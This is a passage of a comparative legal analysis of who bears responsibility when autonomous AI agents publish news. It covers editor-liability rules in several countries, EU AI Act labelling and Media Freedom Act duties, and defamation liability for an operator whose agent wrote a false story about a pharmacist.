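French websites come under a 1982 broadcasting law, which parliament extended in 2004 to electronic communication in general. The file of legal texts for the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2011-164 QPC* (2011) gives the law as it stood that year. Article 93-2 requires every service to have a publication director. An individual who provides a service is its director, so the engineer already holds the post, perhaps without knowing it. If a company ran the site, the director would be the company's manager, chair or other legal representative.

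Article 93-3 makes the director the principal offender only if the message was "fixed", meaning recorded in some form, before it reached the public. This protects the head of a radio station from automatic liability for what a guest says live. In *Radio France v. France* (2004), excerpted in the same file, the European Court of Human Rights explained that the provision punishes directors who could have checked content before broadcast but failed to do so.

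An agent's written article almost certainly meets this condition, because the software saves the text before the site displays it. The interval may be less than a second, but the engineer could lengthen it by adding an approval step, so there is an opportunity to check the text.

The engineer's best counterargument comes from a case about a residents' association in Noisy-le-Grand, near Paris, whose website carried unscreened messages from readers. An appeal court concluded that the messages had not been fixed in advance and that the site's director was not liable for them. If fixation depends on screening, the output of an unattended agent isn't fixed either. But the association was carrying other people's messages, while the engineer's own system wrote the story about the pharmacist. It would also be strange if a director could avoid the duty to check content by never checking it.

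The engineer might still be liable even after winning this point. France's highest criminal court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the Noisy-le-Grand judgment in 2010. It held that the person who took the initiative in creating the site could be prosecuted as its "producer", the last step in the online cascade, and could not use a failure to monitor the message as a defence. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews the constitutionality of statutes, summarised this rule in *CC, n° 2011-164 QPC, 16 septembre 2011, M. Antoine J* (2011) and upheld Article 93-3, with a reservation on how courts may interpret it. Cour de cassation (2012) then applied the reservation, holding that a producer is liable for users' messages only if the producer knew of them before they went online or failed to remove them promptly.

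That exception and a similar one for directors in Article 93-3 itself cover messages from internet users. An agent that writes the site's own articles is not a user, so neither exception applies to the engineer. A court might extend them to other content that no human saw, but that would reward operators for not reviewing what they publish.

The fixation condition matters more for audio. If an agent writes a script and a synthetic voice reads it, the script exists before the broadcast. A model that generates speech while broadcasting is more like a live guest. The French government argued in the Radio France case that, without fixation, prosecutors would have to prove that the director personally took part in broadcasting the statement.

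A director cannot escape liability for fixed content just by saying that he or she never read it. In the Radio France case, the prosecution did not have to prove the director's guilty intent, and the European Court accepted this presumption as reasonable. The director could still point to the good faith of the person who made the statement. French courts assess good faith by looking for a legitimate aim, an absence of personal animosity, a serious inquiry and measured language. A language model has no personal animosity toward the pharmacist, but it is hard to say whose good faith the court would assess.

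### Germany: a name and an address

Germany's rules for online media are in the Interstate Media Treaty (*Medienstaatsvertrag*), an agreement between the country's sixteen states. Anyone can start an online news site without a licence or registration, but section 18(2) requires the provider of journalistic and editorial content to name a responsible person and give that person's address. If a site names several people, it must indicate which part each one is responsible for.

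The responsible person must live permanently in Germany, have full legal capacity, and not have lost the right to hold public office through a court ruling. Prosecutors must be able to pursue the person without restriction, which rules out, for example, a member of parliament with immunity. The treaty relaxes the rules on capacity and prosecution for young people who run online media for other young people. An agent has no residence or legal capacity, and nobody can prosecute it.

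The engineer meets these conditions and can put their own name on the site. If the site lists nobody, or lists someone ineligible, the provider commits an administrative offence and faces a fine.

The responsible person's duties are less clear. The contents list of the *Medienstaatsvertrag (MStV)* (2020) puts section 18 under duties to provide information. The duty of care and the right of reply are in sections 19 and 20, which bind the provider. Many state press laws go further for print and make it an offence for a responsible editor to let punishable material into the paper, even through negligence. Section 18(2) creates no such offence for websites. It gives the pharmacist a name and an address for a lawyer's letter, but the pharmacist would still need a rule from general civil or criminal law to win damages or a conviction.

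The duty of care could be more useful to the engineer. In the December 2025 text of the treaty (REVOSax, *MStV*, 2025), Section 6 requires broadcasters to check the truth and origin of news before transmitting it, with the care that the circumstances demand. Section 19 imposes a similar duty on online news. Neither section requires a human to do the checking, so the engineer could argue that an AI verifier did it. The argument would be more convincing for Redazione Zero, whose verifiers can block an article, than for a site whose agent rewrites whatever it finds.

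The engineer might also deny that a site without editors is journalistic and editorial. If the argument succeeded, section 18(2) would not apply. But the site would then have difficulty claiming the exemptions from data protection law that section 23 gives to journalism.

If the engineer instead names a brother-in-law in Hanover who reads none of the content and has no password, the notice probably satisfies the wording of section 18(2), because he meets the listed conditions. A regulator could still object that a man with no say over the content is not really responsible for it. The engineer, as provider, would still have the duties of care and reply. The rules may also change. In August 2026 the Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026) put another set of amendments to the treaty before the city's parliament.

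### Italy: failing to read can be a crime

Italy's 1948 press law requires every newspaper to have a responsible director (*direttore responsabile*). A 1963 law reserves the post, with limited exceptions, for members of the Order of Journalists, the profession's official body, so an engineer who isn't a member normally cannot take it.

Article 57 of the Penal Code, which Catalisano (2018) quotes in full in *Responsabilità direttore giornale per omesso controllo*, makes the responsible director of a periodical liable for negligence when someone commits a crime by means of the periodical and the director failed to exercise the control needed to prevent it. The court starts from the penalty for the underlying crime and reduces it by up to a third.

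Italy's Court of Cassation held in a 2002 judgment, reproduced in Foroeuropeo's *Diffamazione a mezzo stampa e di omessocontrollo* (2002), that directors have a legal obligation to know everything their paper publishes and to supervise it actively. A straw director who reads nothing is therefore in more danger in Italy than in Germany, because Article 57 punishes the failure to read.

The Court of Cassation at first held that Article 57 did not cover websites, a position that Vimercati (2023) describes as unanimous and long undisputed. In 2015 the court's Joint Chambers broadened the meaning of "press" to include online newspapers, in a case about when the authorities may seize them. In *Il revirement della Cassazione*, Vimercati traces how the court went on to apply Article 57 to the directors of online newspapers.

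In one case from this period, which resembles the pharmacist's, an online publication ran an unsigned article, and nothing showed that the director had written it. The appeal court cleared him because it held that Article 57 did not apply to the director of an online publication. Corte di cassazione (2018) found this reasoning wrong in law.

Not all lower courts followed. In the case that Vimercati discussed in 2023, the Milan appeal court again ruled that Article 57 did not apply to online directors. Corte di cassazione (2023) dealt with an Article 57 charge against the director of the news site ilfattoquotidiano.it over a 2016 article about a politician. Melzi d'Eril (2024) compares the case law to a pendulum and blames parliament for refusing to deal with the subject as a whole.

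Melzi d'Eril also suggests that Article 57 has been central to so many online cases because articles on the internet were often unsigned, and it was easier to charge the person listed as director than to find out who had written them. On an agent-run site, there would be no human writer to find.

Article 57 applies only "if a crime is committed", and criminal defamation in Italy requires intent. Someone presumably intended to publish an unsigned article, even if that person is unknown. But if an agent wrote the story about the pharmacist and no human knew about it, a defence lawyer could argue that nobody committed defamation, so the director had no crime to prevent. The wording favours the director, and courts should not stretch criminal statutes to fill gaps. A court might still reject the argument as absurd, since Article 57 exists to punish inattention.

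The engineer may not need a responsible director at all, because an online newspaper in Italy has to register only if it wants public subsidies, and an unregistered site can operate without one. Article 57 would then probably apply to nobody, and prosecutors would have to show that the engineer personally committed defamation. This creates a perverse incentive, because a journalist who agrees to supervise the agent risks prosecution for doing it badly, while an engineer who appoints nobody avoids that risk.

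### Sweden: protection in exchange for a publisher

The Swedish government inquiry *Yttrandefrihetsgrundlagen och Internet* proposed that people outside the established media should be able to obtain constitutional protection for what they publish online by appointing a responsible publisher (*ansvarig utgivare*) and obtaining a certificate. Traditional media companies receive this protection automatically. Other sites can apply for the certificate or remain under ordinary law.

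Mediemyndigheten, the media authority, issues the certificate, and applying for one is fairly simple. The statute in Svensk författningssamling (2023), the official series of Swedish laws, calls a website a "database" and requires its registered name to include the domain name. Under the rules in Svensk författningssamling (2024), a certificate expires after ten years unless the holder applies to renew it, and the authority sends a reminder beforehand.

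The publisher must live in Sweden and cannot be a minor, bankrupt or under a court-appointed administrator. The Fundamental Law on Freedom of Expression, part of Sweden's constitution, gives the publisher the power to supervise publication and to keep anything out. Any restriction on that power has no effect, including one an owner writes into a contract.

In return, the publisher takes nearly all the criminal liability. The Swedish Kennel Club's guide *Publicering på internet* warns that the publisher alone is criminally responsible for what appears on a site with a certificate. The site must always have a publisher and must display the names of the publisher and whoever appointed them. It must also keep a record of its content for six months, which would help the pharmacist if the agent later deleted the story.

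An author who works for such a site generally faces no prosecution for what it publishes, so the absence of a human author matters much less than it does in Italy. The law also treats everything on the site as having appeared with the publisher's knowledge and consent, so the publisher cannot plead ignorance. This rule was written for publishers who were too busy to read every story, but it applies equally if the publisher reads none of them. If the engineer obtained a certificate and took the post, a court would treat them as having read and approved the story about the pharmacist.

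Sweden's constitution also moves liability to whoever appointed the publisher if the appointment was a sham or the publisher was obviously unable to exercise the powers of the post. An engineer who appointed a retired uncle with no access to the site would be liable in the uncle's place. The case would be less clear if the uncle had a password and real authority but never logged in. Going by the wording, he would probably remain responsible, since he could have used his powers.

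The system's weakness is that it is voluntary. An engineer without a certificate has no responsible publisher, so prosecutors must rely on ordinary criminal law, which normally requires them to show what the engineer did and knew. Someone who wants to avoid responsibility has little reason to apply. The certificate offers valuable benefits in exchange, including strong protection for sources, but an agent that rewrites other sites' articles has no sources to protect.

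The certificate is not a mark of quality either, and companies that sell searchable databases of personal information have also obtained it. A 2025/26 committee report from the Swedish parliament has sections on such search services and on whether podcasts should have to appoint a responsible publisher.

### India and China

India's Press and Registration of Periodicals Act 2023, which replaced a colonial law of 1867, defines an editor as the person who controls the selection of what a periodical publishes. This is stricter about straw editors than a list of personal conditions, because someone who merely lends a name does not control the selection. It is also harder to apply when an agent picks the stories, because the engineer chose the agent and could overrule it, which might count as control.

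The act covers printed periodicals, so the question would arise only if the engineer printed the agent's articles. The owner would then have to register the title, and someone who kept publishing an unregistered periodical after an order to stop could go to prison. News websites come under information technology rules from 2021, parts of which courts have suspended. The rules provide for a grievance officer based in India, who receives complaints but need not edit anything.

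China requires an internet news service to get a permit before it publishes, under provisions that the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2017. The applicant must be an organisation with legal personality. The service must appoint a chief editor with overall responsibility for its content and report the appointment to the authorities. The chief editor must be a Chinese citizen with relevant experience. The service also needs full-time news editors and people to review content.

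The engineer could not get a permit as an individual, and an agent with no staff would not meet the other conditions. If the site ran without a permit, the regulator could order it to stop and impose a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan. A chief editor would be responsible for all of the site's content, even without reading it.

Of the six systems, China's makes it hardest to run a fully unattended outlet lawfully. But it also lets the state decide who may publish news, and a chief editor who answers to the state has reason to suppress true stories as well as false ones. Having a named editor therefore does not guarantee good journalism, and nineteenth-century governments did not create the post for that purpose.

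### No post to fill in the UK and the US

No law in the United Kingdom or the United States requires a newspaper or website to name an editor. A nineteenth-century British statute requires printers to put their name and address on what they print, and commercial websites must identify the business that runs them. Newspapers that join a press self-regulator accept further obligations, but membership is voluntary.

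In the United States, a legal duty to name an editor would probably conflict with the First Amendment, which protects anonymous publication. The nearest equivalent is a requirement that publications using the Postal Service's cheaper periodicals rate file a yearly statement identifying their editor, publisher and owner. This doesn't apply to websites, so The Wire by Acutus could lawfully leave its masthead blank, and The Dissent can list two agents as its editors.

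The engineer therefore has no responsible editor's post to fill or neglect in either country. The pharmacist would have to rely on defamation law, where liability depends on who published the story and, in many cases, how much care they took.

| Country | Who can hold the post | The engineer's position | If the named person reads nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | The individual who provides the site, or a company's legal head | Publication director automatically | Still liable for content fixed before publication |
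| Germany | A resident with full legal capacity whom prosecutors can pursue | Must name someone eligible, and can name themselves | Probably satisfies section 18(2), but the provider keeps its duties |
| Italy | Normally a member of the Order of Journalists | Needs a director only if the site registers | Breaches the duty to supervise, but Article 57 also requires an underlying crime |
| Sweden | A resident adult who is not bankrupt or under an administrator | No post without a certificate; with one, can appoint themselves | Liable as if they had approved everything; if the appointment is a sham, whoever made it is liable |
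| India | Whoever controls the selection of items in a periodical | The 2023 act does not cover the website | Probably not the editor, unless they control the selection in some other way |
| China | A Chinese citizen with relevant experience | Cannot obtain a permit as an individual | Still has overall responsibility |
| UK and US | No such post | Nothing to fill | Not applicable |

### No ruling on AI yet

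No court or media regulator appears to have decided whether an AI system can be a responsible editor. The Italian journalists' union raised a fairly similar issue when it complained to Agcom about "Martina Fogli", an invented correspondent in Ferrara. But Fogli was presented as a reporter, and an outlet that invents reporters can still have a real person as its director, the post that carries the editor's legal responsibility.

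Courts may never directly test whether an agent can be the responsible editor, because registration requires a date of birth and an agent has none. More likely, a human director will one day tell a court that the agent acted alone. Merket and Salmeri have said they would not use that excuse. If an Italian director did, the courts would have to decide whether Article 57 can apply when no human committed the underlying crime.

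Operators in the EU also have a practical reason to be careful about whom they name as editor. The EU's rules on labelling AI-generated text treat human review and editorial responsibility separately, so a name on the masthead does not prove that anyone read the article.

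## What do EU rules require when no human reviews the text?

EU law allows an outlet to publish AI-written news that no human has read, provided it tells readers that AI wrote the text. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, requires this disclosure. An outlet can omit the disclosure if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Media Freedom Act also gives outlets that use human review some protection when large social networks want to remove their posts.

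### Who has to label what

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required deployers to disclose when an AI system generated or altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The act defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, other than for private purposes.

At an autonomous outlet, the deployer of the AI system is normally the outlet's operator. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026), deciding what to use a system for, and how, is enough to make someone its deployer, even without technical control over it. The engineer who built the local news site is therefore the deployer, even if the agent has run untouched for months. If a company ran the site, the company would be the deployer, not its employees. A platform that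 only passes on other people's articles is not a deployer either. If the rule had existed in 2024, Microsoft would probably not have had to label the BNN story about Dave Fanning that its portal carried.

The act might not apply to the engineer if the site is a hobby. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, treats an individual's use of AI as professional if it regularly brings in money or belongs to some other business, trade or freelance activity. Its example of private use is a person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media, so publishing to the world does not by itself make someone a deployer. The engineer could argue that running a site with no advertising, subscribers or sponsors is also private use, though an authority might answer that publishing news around the clock is hardly a private activity.

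Operators outside the EU are covered if they foresee that people in the EU will use the output, for instance because they direct or authorise its distribution there. The guidelines count posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as authorising distribution, which makes this condition easy to meet. The operator of a local site such as Tucson Daily Brief could still argue that any European readers found it through channels the operator neither foresaw nor controlled.

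Matters of public interest include politics, public services, the courts, health, consumer safety, and any economic or cultural development that might be publicly debated. An AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision qualifies, and so does a lifestyle site's comparison of diets for people with a particular disease. A fantasy novel does not qualify. Neither does a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it, because it is not published.

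Article 50(4) covers sound and pictures under a separate rule on deepfakes, which has no exception for human review. An editor who approves a script and has a cloned voice read it on a podcast may be able to publish the script unlabelled but still have to disclose the voice.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized businesses. An outlet with a turnover of €20,000 a year could therefore be fined at most €600, not far above what a 404 Media reporter spent setting up an automated site. The guidelines also require fines to be dissuasive, but an authority cannot exceed the limit to make them so.

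### What counts as human review

The exception applies only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. An article that nobody reviewed therefore still needs a label, even if the outlet names a publisher.

The European Commission defines human review as one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examining a text's substance. The reviewers must at least check the facts. The Commission defines editorial control as the power, "exercised in practice", to approve, alter or reject a text's substance on substantive grounds, and gives an editor-in-chief as an example of someone who has it.

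Several common practices fall short of both definitions. Spelling and grammar checks are too superficial, an editorial policy is not enough on its own, and automated review doesn't count at all. Nor does an editor's approval if the editor never engaged with the substance. The guidelines give three examples of text that still needs a label:

- articles on EU policy that a website posts without any deliberate human review or editorial control
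- articles that a second AI system reviews and edits, after which a human editor makes only a superficial check of the grammar
- a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that no competent person has reviewed

The second example is close to the setup at several of the AI-native newsrooms. Redazione Zero's AI verifiers probably protect against errors better than a tired person skimming the text, but their checks are still automated review, so the site has to label its articles. Emilio Salmeri's decisions on complaints do not change this, because they come after publication. Moj Kraj's scoring filter also does not count as human review if the score alone decides what appears.

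The Commission's narrower reading of "editorial control" makes better sense of the rule, although its guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. An operator could argue that because the act says human review *or* editorial control, the second must mean something other than reading, and that a person who chooses the sources, writes the instructions and sets the standard of evidence already controls the content. Ryan Merket holds roughly this view of an editor's job. But almost every operator gives an agent instructions, so if that were enough, almost none would have to use the label.

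The guidelines are less clear about how much an editor-in-chief must personally read. One passing example is an AI-generated summary in a newspaper, "subject to editorial control of the respective editor-in-chief". Editors-in-chief of large newspapers do not read every summary, so the Commission presumably accepts that they delegate the work to staff, but it rules out delegating all of the work to software.

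If an outlet reviews only some articles before publication, the duty to label probably varies by article, because the exception depends on whether that particular text was reviewed. If the act applies to RuntimeWire, Merket could leave the label off a risky story he checked before publication but would need it on a routine funding report he read only afterwards, so the labels would appear on the articles the software rated safest.

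The exception also stops applying if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. This matters for agents that keep updating a story as new information arrives, and for sites that translate automatically. The guidelines exempt an AI-supported translation when a human has reviewed the translation. An outlet should therefore label the French translation of an English article if its editor reviewed only the English version.

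### Who holds editorial responsibility

Editorial responsibility is the easier condition to meet. It means ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold it. The Commission wants the term interpreted in line with the Media Freedom Act's definition, which is based on effective control, but treats it as a distinct concept that can also apply to organisations outside the media.

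Salmeri appears to meet this condition already as Redazione Zero's publisher, but the site's articles still need a label because nobody reviewed them.

The outlet should publish the identity and contact details of whoever holds the responsibility, somewhere readers can easily find them. A website can put them in its terms and conditions. Acutus named nobody, so it would not have met this requirement. But the guidelines accept the details of a "function", so a job title and a working email address may be enough. RunAgentRun's "RAR Editor" could therefore satisfy the publicity requirement, but only if a real person or company holds the responsibility under that title.

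### What the Code of Practice adds

Operators that want more certainty can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June. An operator that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information.

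Under the code, the label's main element is the letters "AI", and readers must notice it without clicking or searching. For text, the label can go above the article, near the headline or in the publication details at the start. A sentence on an "About" page does not meet this standard, even if it is frank about the use of agents. The Commission offers free icons reading "AI generated" and "AI modified" because people in its user tests understood the explicit wording better.

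Outlets that rely on review to avoid the label must adopt a policy that identifies the person or company with editorial responsibility and describes the staff and procedures that ensure review before publication. Media companies already subject to editorial standards and to a regulator or press council can use their existing procedures instead.

No signatory has to document the review of individual articles. This spares newsrooms a lot of paperwork and helps them protect their sources, but it also leaves authorities without the evidence they would need to detect a sham review. Outsiders know about Acutus's 44-second reviews only because its software kept a record and left it exposed. A more careful operator could follow the code without keeping such a log.

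The code also has a drafting problem, because it requires signatories to label text only if it had no human review or editorial control *and* nobody holds editorial responsibility for it. Read literally, this would excuse an unattended outlet as soon as it named a publisher. The act itself requires a label if either that oversight or editorial responsibility is missing. The act prevails, so an operator who relied on the code's definition would be taking a risk.

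By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, 219 of which had signed the section on labelling (European Commission, 2026). Most are businesses such as advertising agencies and consultancies. The news outlets are mainly Lithuanian (including Delfi, 15min and Lrytas) or Greek (including Alter Ego Media and Dimokratia.gr). Neither Redazione Zero nor Moj Kraj appears under its own name. An established publisher that reviews its AI text can rely on the exception without signing, so the low number of newspapers does not necessarily indicate resistance.

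### Protection on large platforms

The AI Act lets an outlet label its articles instead of reviewing them, but Article 18 of the Media Freedom Act does not. Article 18 restricts how very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, remove media content that breaks their terms and conditions. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt* (Pitz, 2026), the rule covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube.

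Before removing a protected outlet's post or making it less visible, the platform must explain its reasons and normally give the outlet 24 hours to reply, but the platform still makes the final decision. Protected outlets also get priority when they complain, and they have a right to talks with a platform that repeatedly restricts them without good grounds. The advance notice is not required when the platform is removing illegal content, so the false story about the pharmacist would probably not get the 24 hours even if the site were protected.

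To qualify, an outlet must declare to the platform that it is a media service provider, publishes the required ownership information, is editorially independent of governments and political parties, and answers to a regulator or a recognised self-regulatory body such as a press council. It must also declare that it does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. This last commitment covers everything the outlet provides, whether or not it concerns a matter of public interest, and labelling content as AI-generated does not exempt it.

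In February, the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) told platforms to require an electronic signature and a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from software, so that bots cannot submit declarations automatically. These checks show at most that a human filled in the form, and that person may never look at the articles. In March, TikTok was still asking outlets to fill in a Word document and email it, according to the EBU (2026), the association of Europe's public broadcasters. An agent could presumably do that.

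Platforms largely have to trust an outlet's AI declaration. An outlet may explain who reviews its AI content, but a platform cannot reject the declaration because the explanation is missing. Regulators, press councils and fact-checkers can report a false declaration, and the platform may then invalidate it. If the report comes from a fact-checker or another civil society group, the platform should first ask the regulator or press council to confirm the problem. A press council knows its members but may not know whether a given member reads its own articles.

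### The publishers' distinction

The condition on AI came from the European Parliament. During the negotiations, the magazine publishers' association EMMA agreed that "pure AI media offerings" should not receive protection, but argued that a publication should not lose protection for running an AI-generated weather, sports or stock ticker. EMMA and the newspaper publishers' association ENPA repeated the argument when the Commission consulted on its guidelines. They wanted the rules to protect publications that use AI under editorial responsibility, but not pure AI media, which they said often steal content from legitimate outlets or impersonate them.

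The associations have a commercial interest in this because their members compete with such sites for readers. Their complaint about copying is still fair, since many AI content farms do little else. But their two categories leave out automated outlets with a publisher who accepts responsibility, such as Redazione Zero.

The February guidelines protect AI-generated content if the outlet subjects it to review or control, which covers most AI-assisted journalism. They make no exception for tickers, so a newspaper with an automatic weather forecast that nobody checks can truthfully make the declaration only if choosing and supervising the feed counts as editorial control. If it does, the operator of an autonomous site could claim editorial control over a whole newspaper on the same basis. The Media Freedom Act guidelines do not define editorial control, and the Commission's stricter definition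 from July concerns the AI Act. The declaration's wording does not distinguish between a temperature and an accusation of theft, though a court reasonably could.

### Three outlets under the rules

The table applies both laws to three outlets that publish local news in the EU and earn money from advertising.

| Outlet | Labelling under the AI Act | Declaration under Article 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, with a clear label on every article | Complies | Cannot truthfully make it |
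| Fully automated, with no labels | In breach | Cannot truthfully make it |
| A person skims each article and approves it, with no labels | In breach if the check is as superficial as it sounds | Probably cannot truthfully make it |

A fully automated outlet that labels its text is lawful under Article 50(4) even though it has no editor. The act makes the operator responsible for the label, but Article 50(4) does not require the operator to read what it publishes or take editorial responsibility for it, so an accurately labelled story can still be completely false. This is consistent with the rule's purpose, which the code describes as informing people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness.

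An outlet that labels its articles instead of paying people to check them saves money but loses the protection of Article 18. Facebook or TikTok can then remove a post that breaks the platform's terms without first giving the outlet 24 hours to object. Labelling does not exempt the outlet from other laws. In Germany, for example, the site must still name a responsible person.

The protection the outlet gives up may be worth little at present. Thomas Bergmann of the EBU told Pitz that platforms were still deleting broadcasters' content and reducing its visibility, often without the required notice. TikTok disputed this. Neither Bergmann nor the other media organisations that Pitz contacted could point to a specific case involving an outlet registered under the act, so it is hard to tell whether platforms are breaking the rule or few outlets have registered. In *Institutionalising platform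 dependence*, van Drunen (2026) argues that the law has a deeper flaw because it leaves the procedure to the platforms, which risks entrenching their power over journalism. If so, an autonomous outlet loses a chance to object, but the platform would have made the final decision either way.

An automated outlet that doesn't label its text breaks the law even if every article is accurate. Its operator could comply in an afternoon by adding a label to the page template, which is much easier than hiring an editor. An operator who leaves the label off probably either expects the label to drive away readers or advertisers, or doesn't know the rule exists.

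The outlet with the superficial check is in a worse legal position than the labelled one, although a person looks at its articles. This seems fair because, without a label, readers may believe that someone has checked the facts. The operator could defend the approvals by pointing to the reviewer's experience or to reading done before the final click, and an authority with no record of individual reviews would struggle to prove that the check was superficial. The best evidence might be a large number of articles per reviewer. Someone who approves 300 articles in an eight-hour shift has 96 seconds for each, which is too little to check the facts in most of them.

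### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine or a formal case over unlabelled news text by early December 2026, four months after the rule began to apply. That is too soon to conclude that the authorities are ignoring it. One month after the rule began to apply, *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) predicted that the new provisions would improve transparency and accountability but would not by themselves solve the wider problems of European democracies. *AI Transparency in European News Media* (Media and Journalism Research Center, 2026) comes from a project that is studying how news organisations interpret the duty and what they tell their audiences.

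National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing, under a system the EU built for checking products. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Watermarks may help them find unlabelled articles. Under the European Commission's code, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have committed to putting an invisible watermark in AI-generated text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Makers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the underlying legal duty. According to the code, watermarks may be less reliable in shorter texts. A watermark, like an AI detector, cannot show whether anyone reviewed the article.

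Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, so the pharmacist could report the engineer's site for a missing label. If the complaint succeeded, the engineer might pay a small fine and would have to put the letters "AI" near the headline. The AI Act would not require the engineer to correct or remove the story, or to compensate the pharmacist. The pharmacist would have to seek those remedies under defamation law.

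## Who counts as the publisher of a defamatory article that no human read?

The pharmacist whom the engineer's site falsely accused of selling stolen medicines would first have to show that the story is legally defamatory. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) explained that a claimant under Delaware law must prove five elements: a defamatory statement, publication to a third party, reference to the claimant, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. In Ireland, the claimant must establish publication, a defamatory meaning and identification, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Law inadequate to AI challenges, DSBA webinar hears*. English law also requires that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation.

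The pharmacist can show most of this with little trouble, since the article named them and accused them of a crime, and local people read it. Publication is harder to prove. In defamation law it means communicating a statement to anyone other than the claimant, and the pharmacist has to identify a person or company that communicated this one.

English judges traditionally held that anyone who helped get the words to readers could be liable, including the newsagent. A claimant can sue a person who repeats a libel as well as the person who first made the statement, according to Oxford University Press's answers for law students. An outlet whose agent rewrites other sites' articles therefore cannot avoid liability by pointing to its source. Liability was also strict, as it still is in Ireland, so a defendant who meant no harm could lose.

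On this approach, the engineer published the story by running the site that carried it. The best English precedent for the engineer's defence is probably *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica*. In that 2009 case, the High Court held that Google had not published a defamatory snippet in its search results, because software had assembled it without human input from search terms the user chose. But the snippet's words came from somebody else's website. The engineer set up a system to write new articles and issue them to the public, which is much closer to what a newspaper does.

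### England: author, editor and publisher

Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996, headed *Responsibility for publication*, gives a defence to people who pass on a libel unknowingly. The defendant must not be the statement's author, editor or publisher, must have taken reasonable care, and must have had no reason to believe that they were contributing to the publication of something defamatory. Anyone who counts as an author, editor or publisher therefore loses the defence, even if they took reasonable care.

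The author is whoever originated the statement, unless that person did not intend it to be published at all. Who originated the story about the pharmacist is unclear. The engineer wrote none of it, but a court could treat the agent as the engineer's tool and attribute its words to the engineer. The exception for unintended publication, which suits someone whose private diary leaks, would not help the engineer much, because the engineer built the agent to publish what it wrote.

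An editor is anyone with "editorial or equivalent responsibility" for the content of the statement or for the decision to publish it. This wording favours treating the engineer as the editor, though less clearly than if it mentioned setting the rules. The engineer chose the sources, wrote the instructions and could delete any article, and the words "or equivalent" extend the definition to people without the title. The engineer could argue that the definition concerns a particular statement, and that nobody at the site made a decision about this one. But a person can have a responsibility without exercising it, as a newspaper editor does while on holiday. If the engineer has no editorial responsibility for the site, then nobody does, which would be an odd result for a law meant to separate those in charge of a publication from those who merely carry it.

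The definition of publisher is easier to apply because it does not depend on anyone having read the article. It means a commercial publisher, whose business is issuing material to the public and who issues the statement in the course of that business. If the engineer's site runs as a business funded by advertising, the engineer is its publisher and cannot use the defence, even if a court decides that the site had no editor. Editorial responsibility therefore matters mainly for someone who runs an autonomous news agent as a hobby.

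Under section 1, someone also does not count as author, editor or publisher if they only do certain things, such as printing the statement or operating a system through which it "is retrieved, copied, distributed or made available in electronic form". Those activities do not include composing the statement, which counts against an operator whose agent wrote the article. Another exclusion covers the operator of a communications system that carries statements from a person over whom the operator has no effective control. This is also hard to apply, because an agent is not a person and the engineer can switch it off.

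While the defence was still a draft, the Lord Chancellor's Department, the ministry responsible for the reform, described the technicians who process and transmit an author's words as the modern equivalent of carriers. It wrote that the defence would never be available to the editor or commercial publisher responsible for the publication. The defence therefore fits a hosting company well, but not the owner of a news site.

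A hobbyist who fell outside all three definitions would still have to prove reasonable care. Courts must consider how much responsibility the defendant had for the content or the decision to publish, the circumstances of publication, and the previous conduct of the author, editor or publisher. Redazione Zero could cite its ban on crime reporting and its AI verifiers as evidence of care, while an operator who lets an agent write about crime with no checks would have very little evidence to offer. Any operator would also find it difficult to claim they had no reason to expect a libel from software that is well known for inventing facts, especially if the site had already corrected similar mistakes.

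Section 10 of the *Defamation Act 2013* protects people who were less involved in the decision to publish. A court can hear a claim against someone who was not the author, editor or publisher only if it is not reasonably practicable to sue someone who was. The Act's official notes describe this as a limit on suing anyone other than the primary publisher. If the pharmacist can sue the engineer, Section 10 should normally keep the web host out of the case.

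The engineer would gain little by arguing that the article had no author, editor or publisher. If the argument succeeded, the court could hear a claim against the engineer under the exception for cases where it is not practicable to sue an author, editor or publisher. The engineer would then need the Section 1 defence, with its test of reasonable care. If the operator exists but nobody can trace them, the same exception may expose the host or another intermediary to a claim.

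Section 5 of the 2013 act provides a separate defence for website operators who did not post the statement themselves, for example because a reader posted it in the comments. The engineer's agent posts through the engineer's own account, so the engineer would struggle to argue that somebody else posted the story.

### The United States: information from another provider

American law gives intermediaries much stronger protection. Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information that another "information content provider" supplied. If someone defames the pharmacist in a Facebook post, the pharmacist can sue that person but not Meta. The Act defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" (quoted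 in Tushnet, 2026, *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*).

The problem for an autonomous outlet is that its own agent wrote the article, so there may be no other content provider. The outlet is itself a content provider if it is even partly responsible for creating the text. The engineer told the agent what to cover and where to look, and the agent wrote sentences that no user had submitted.

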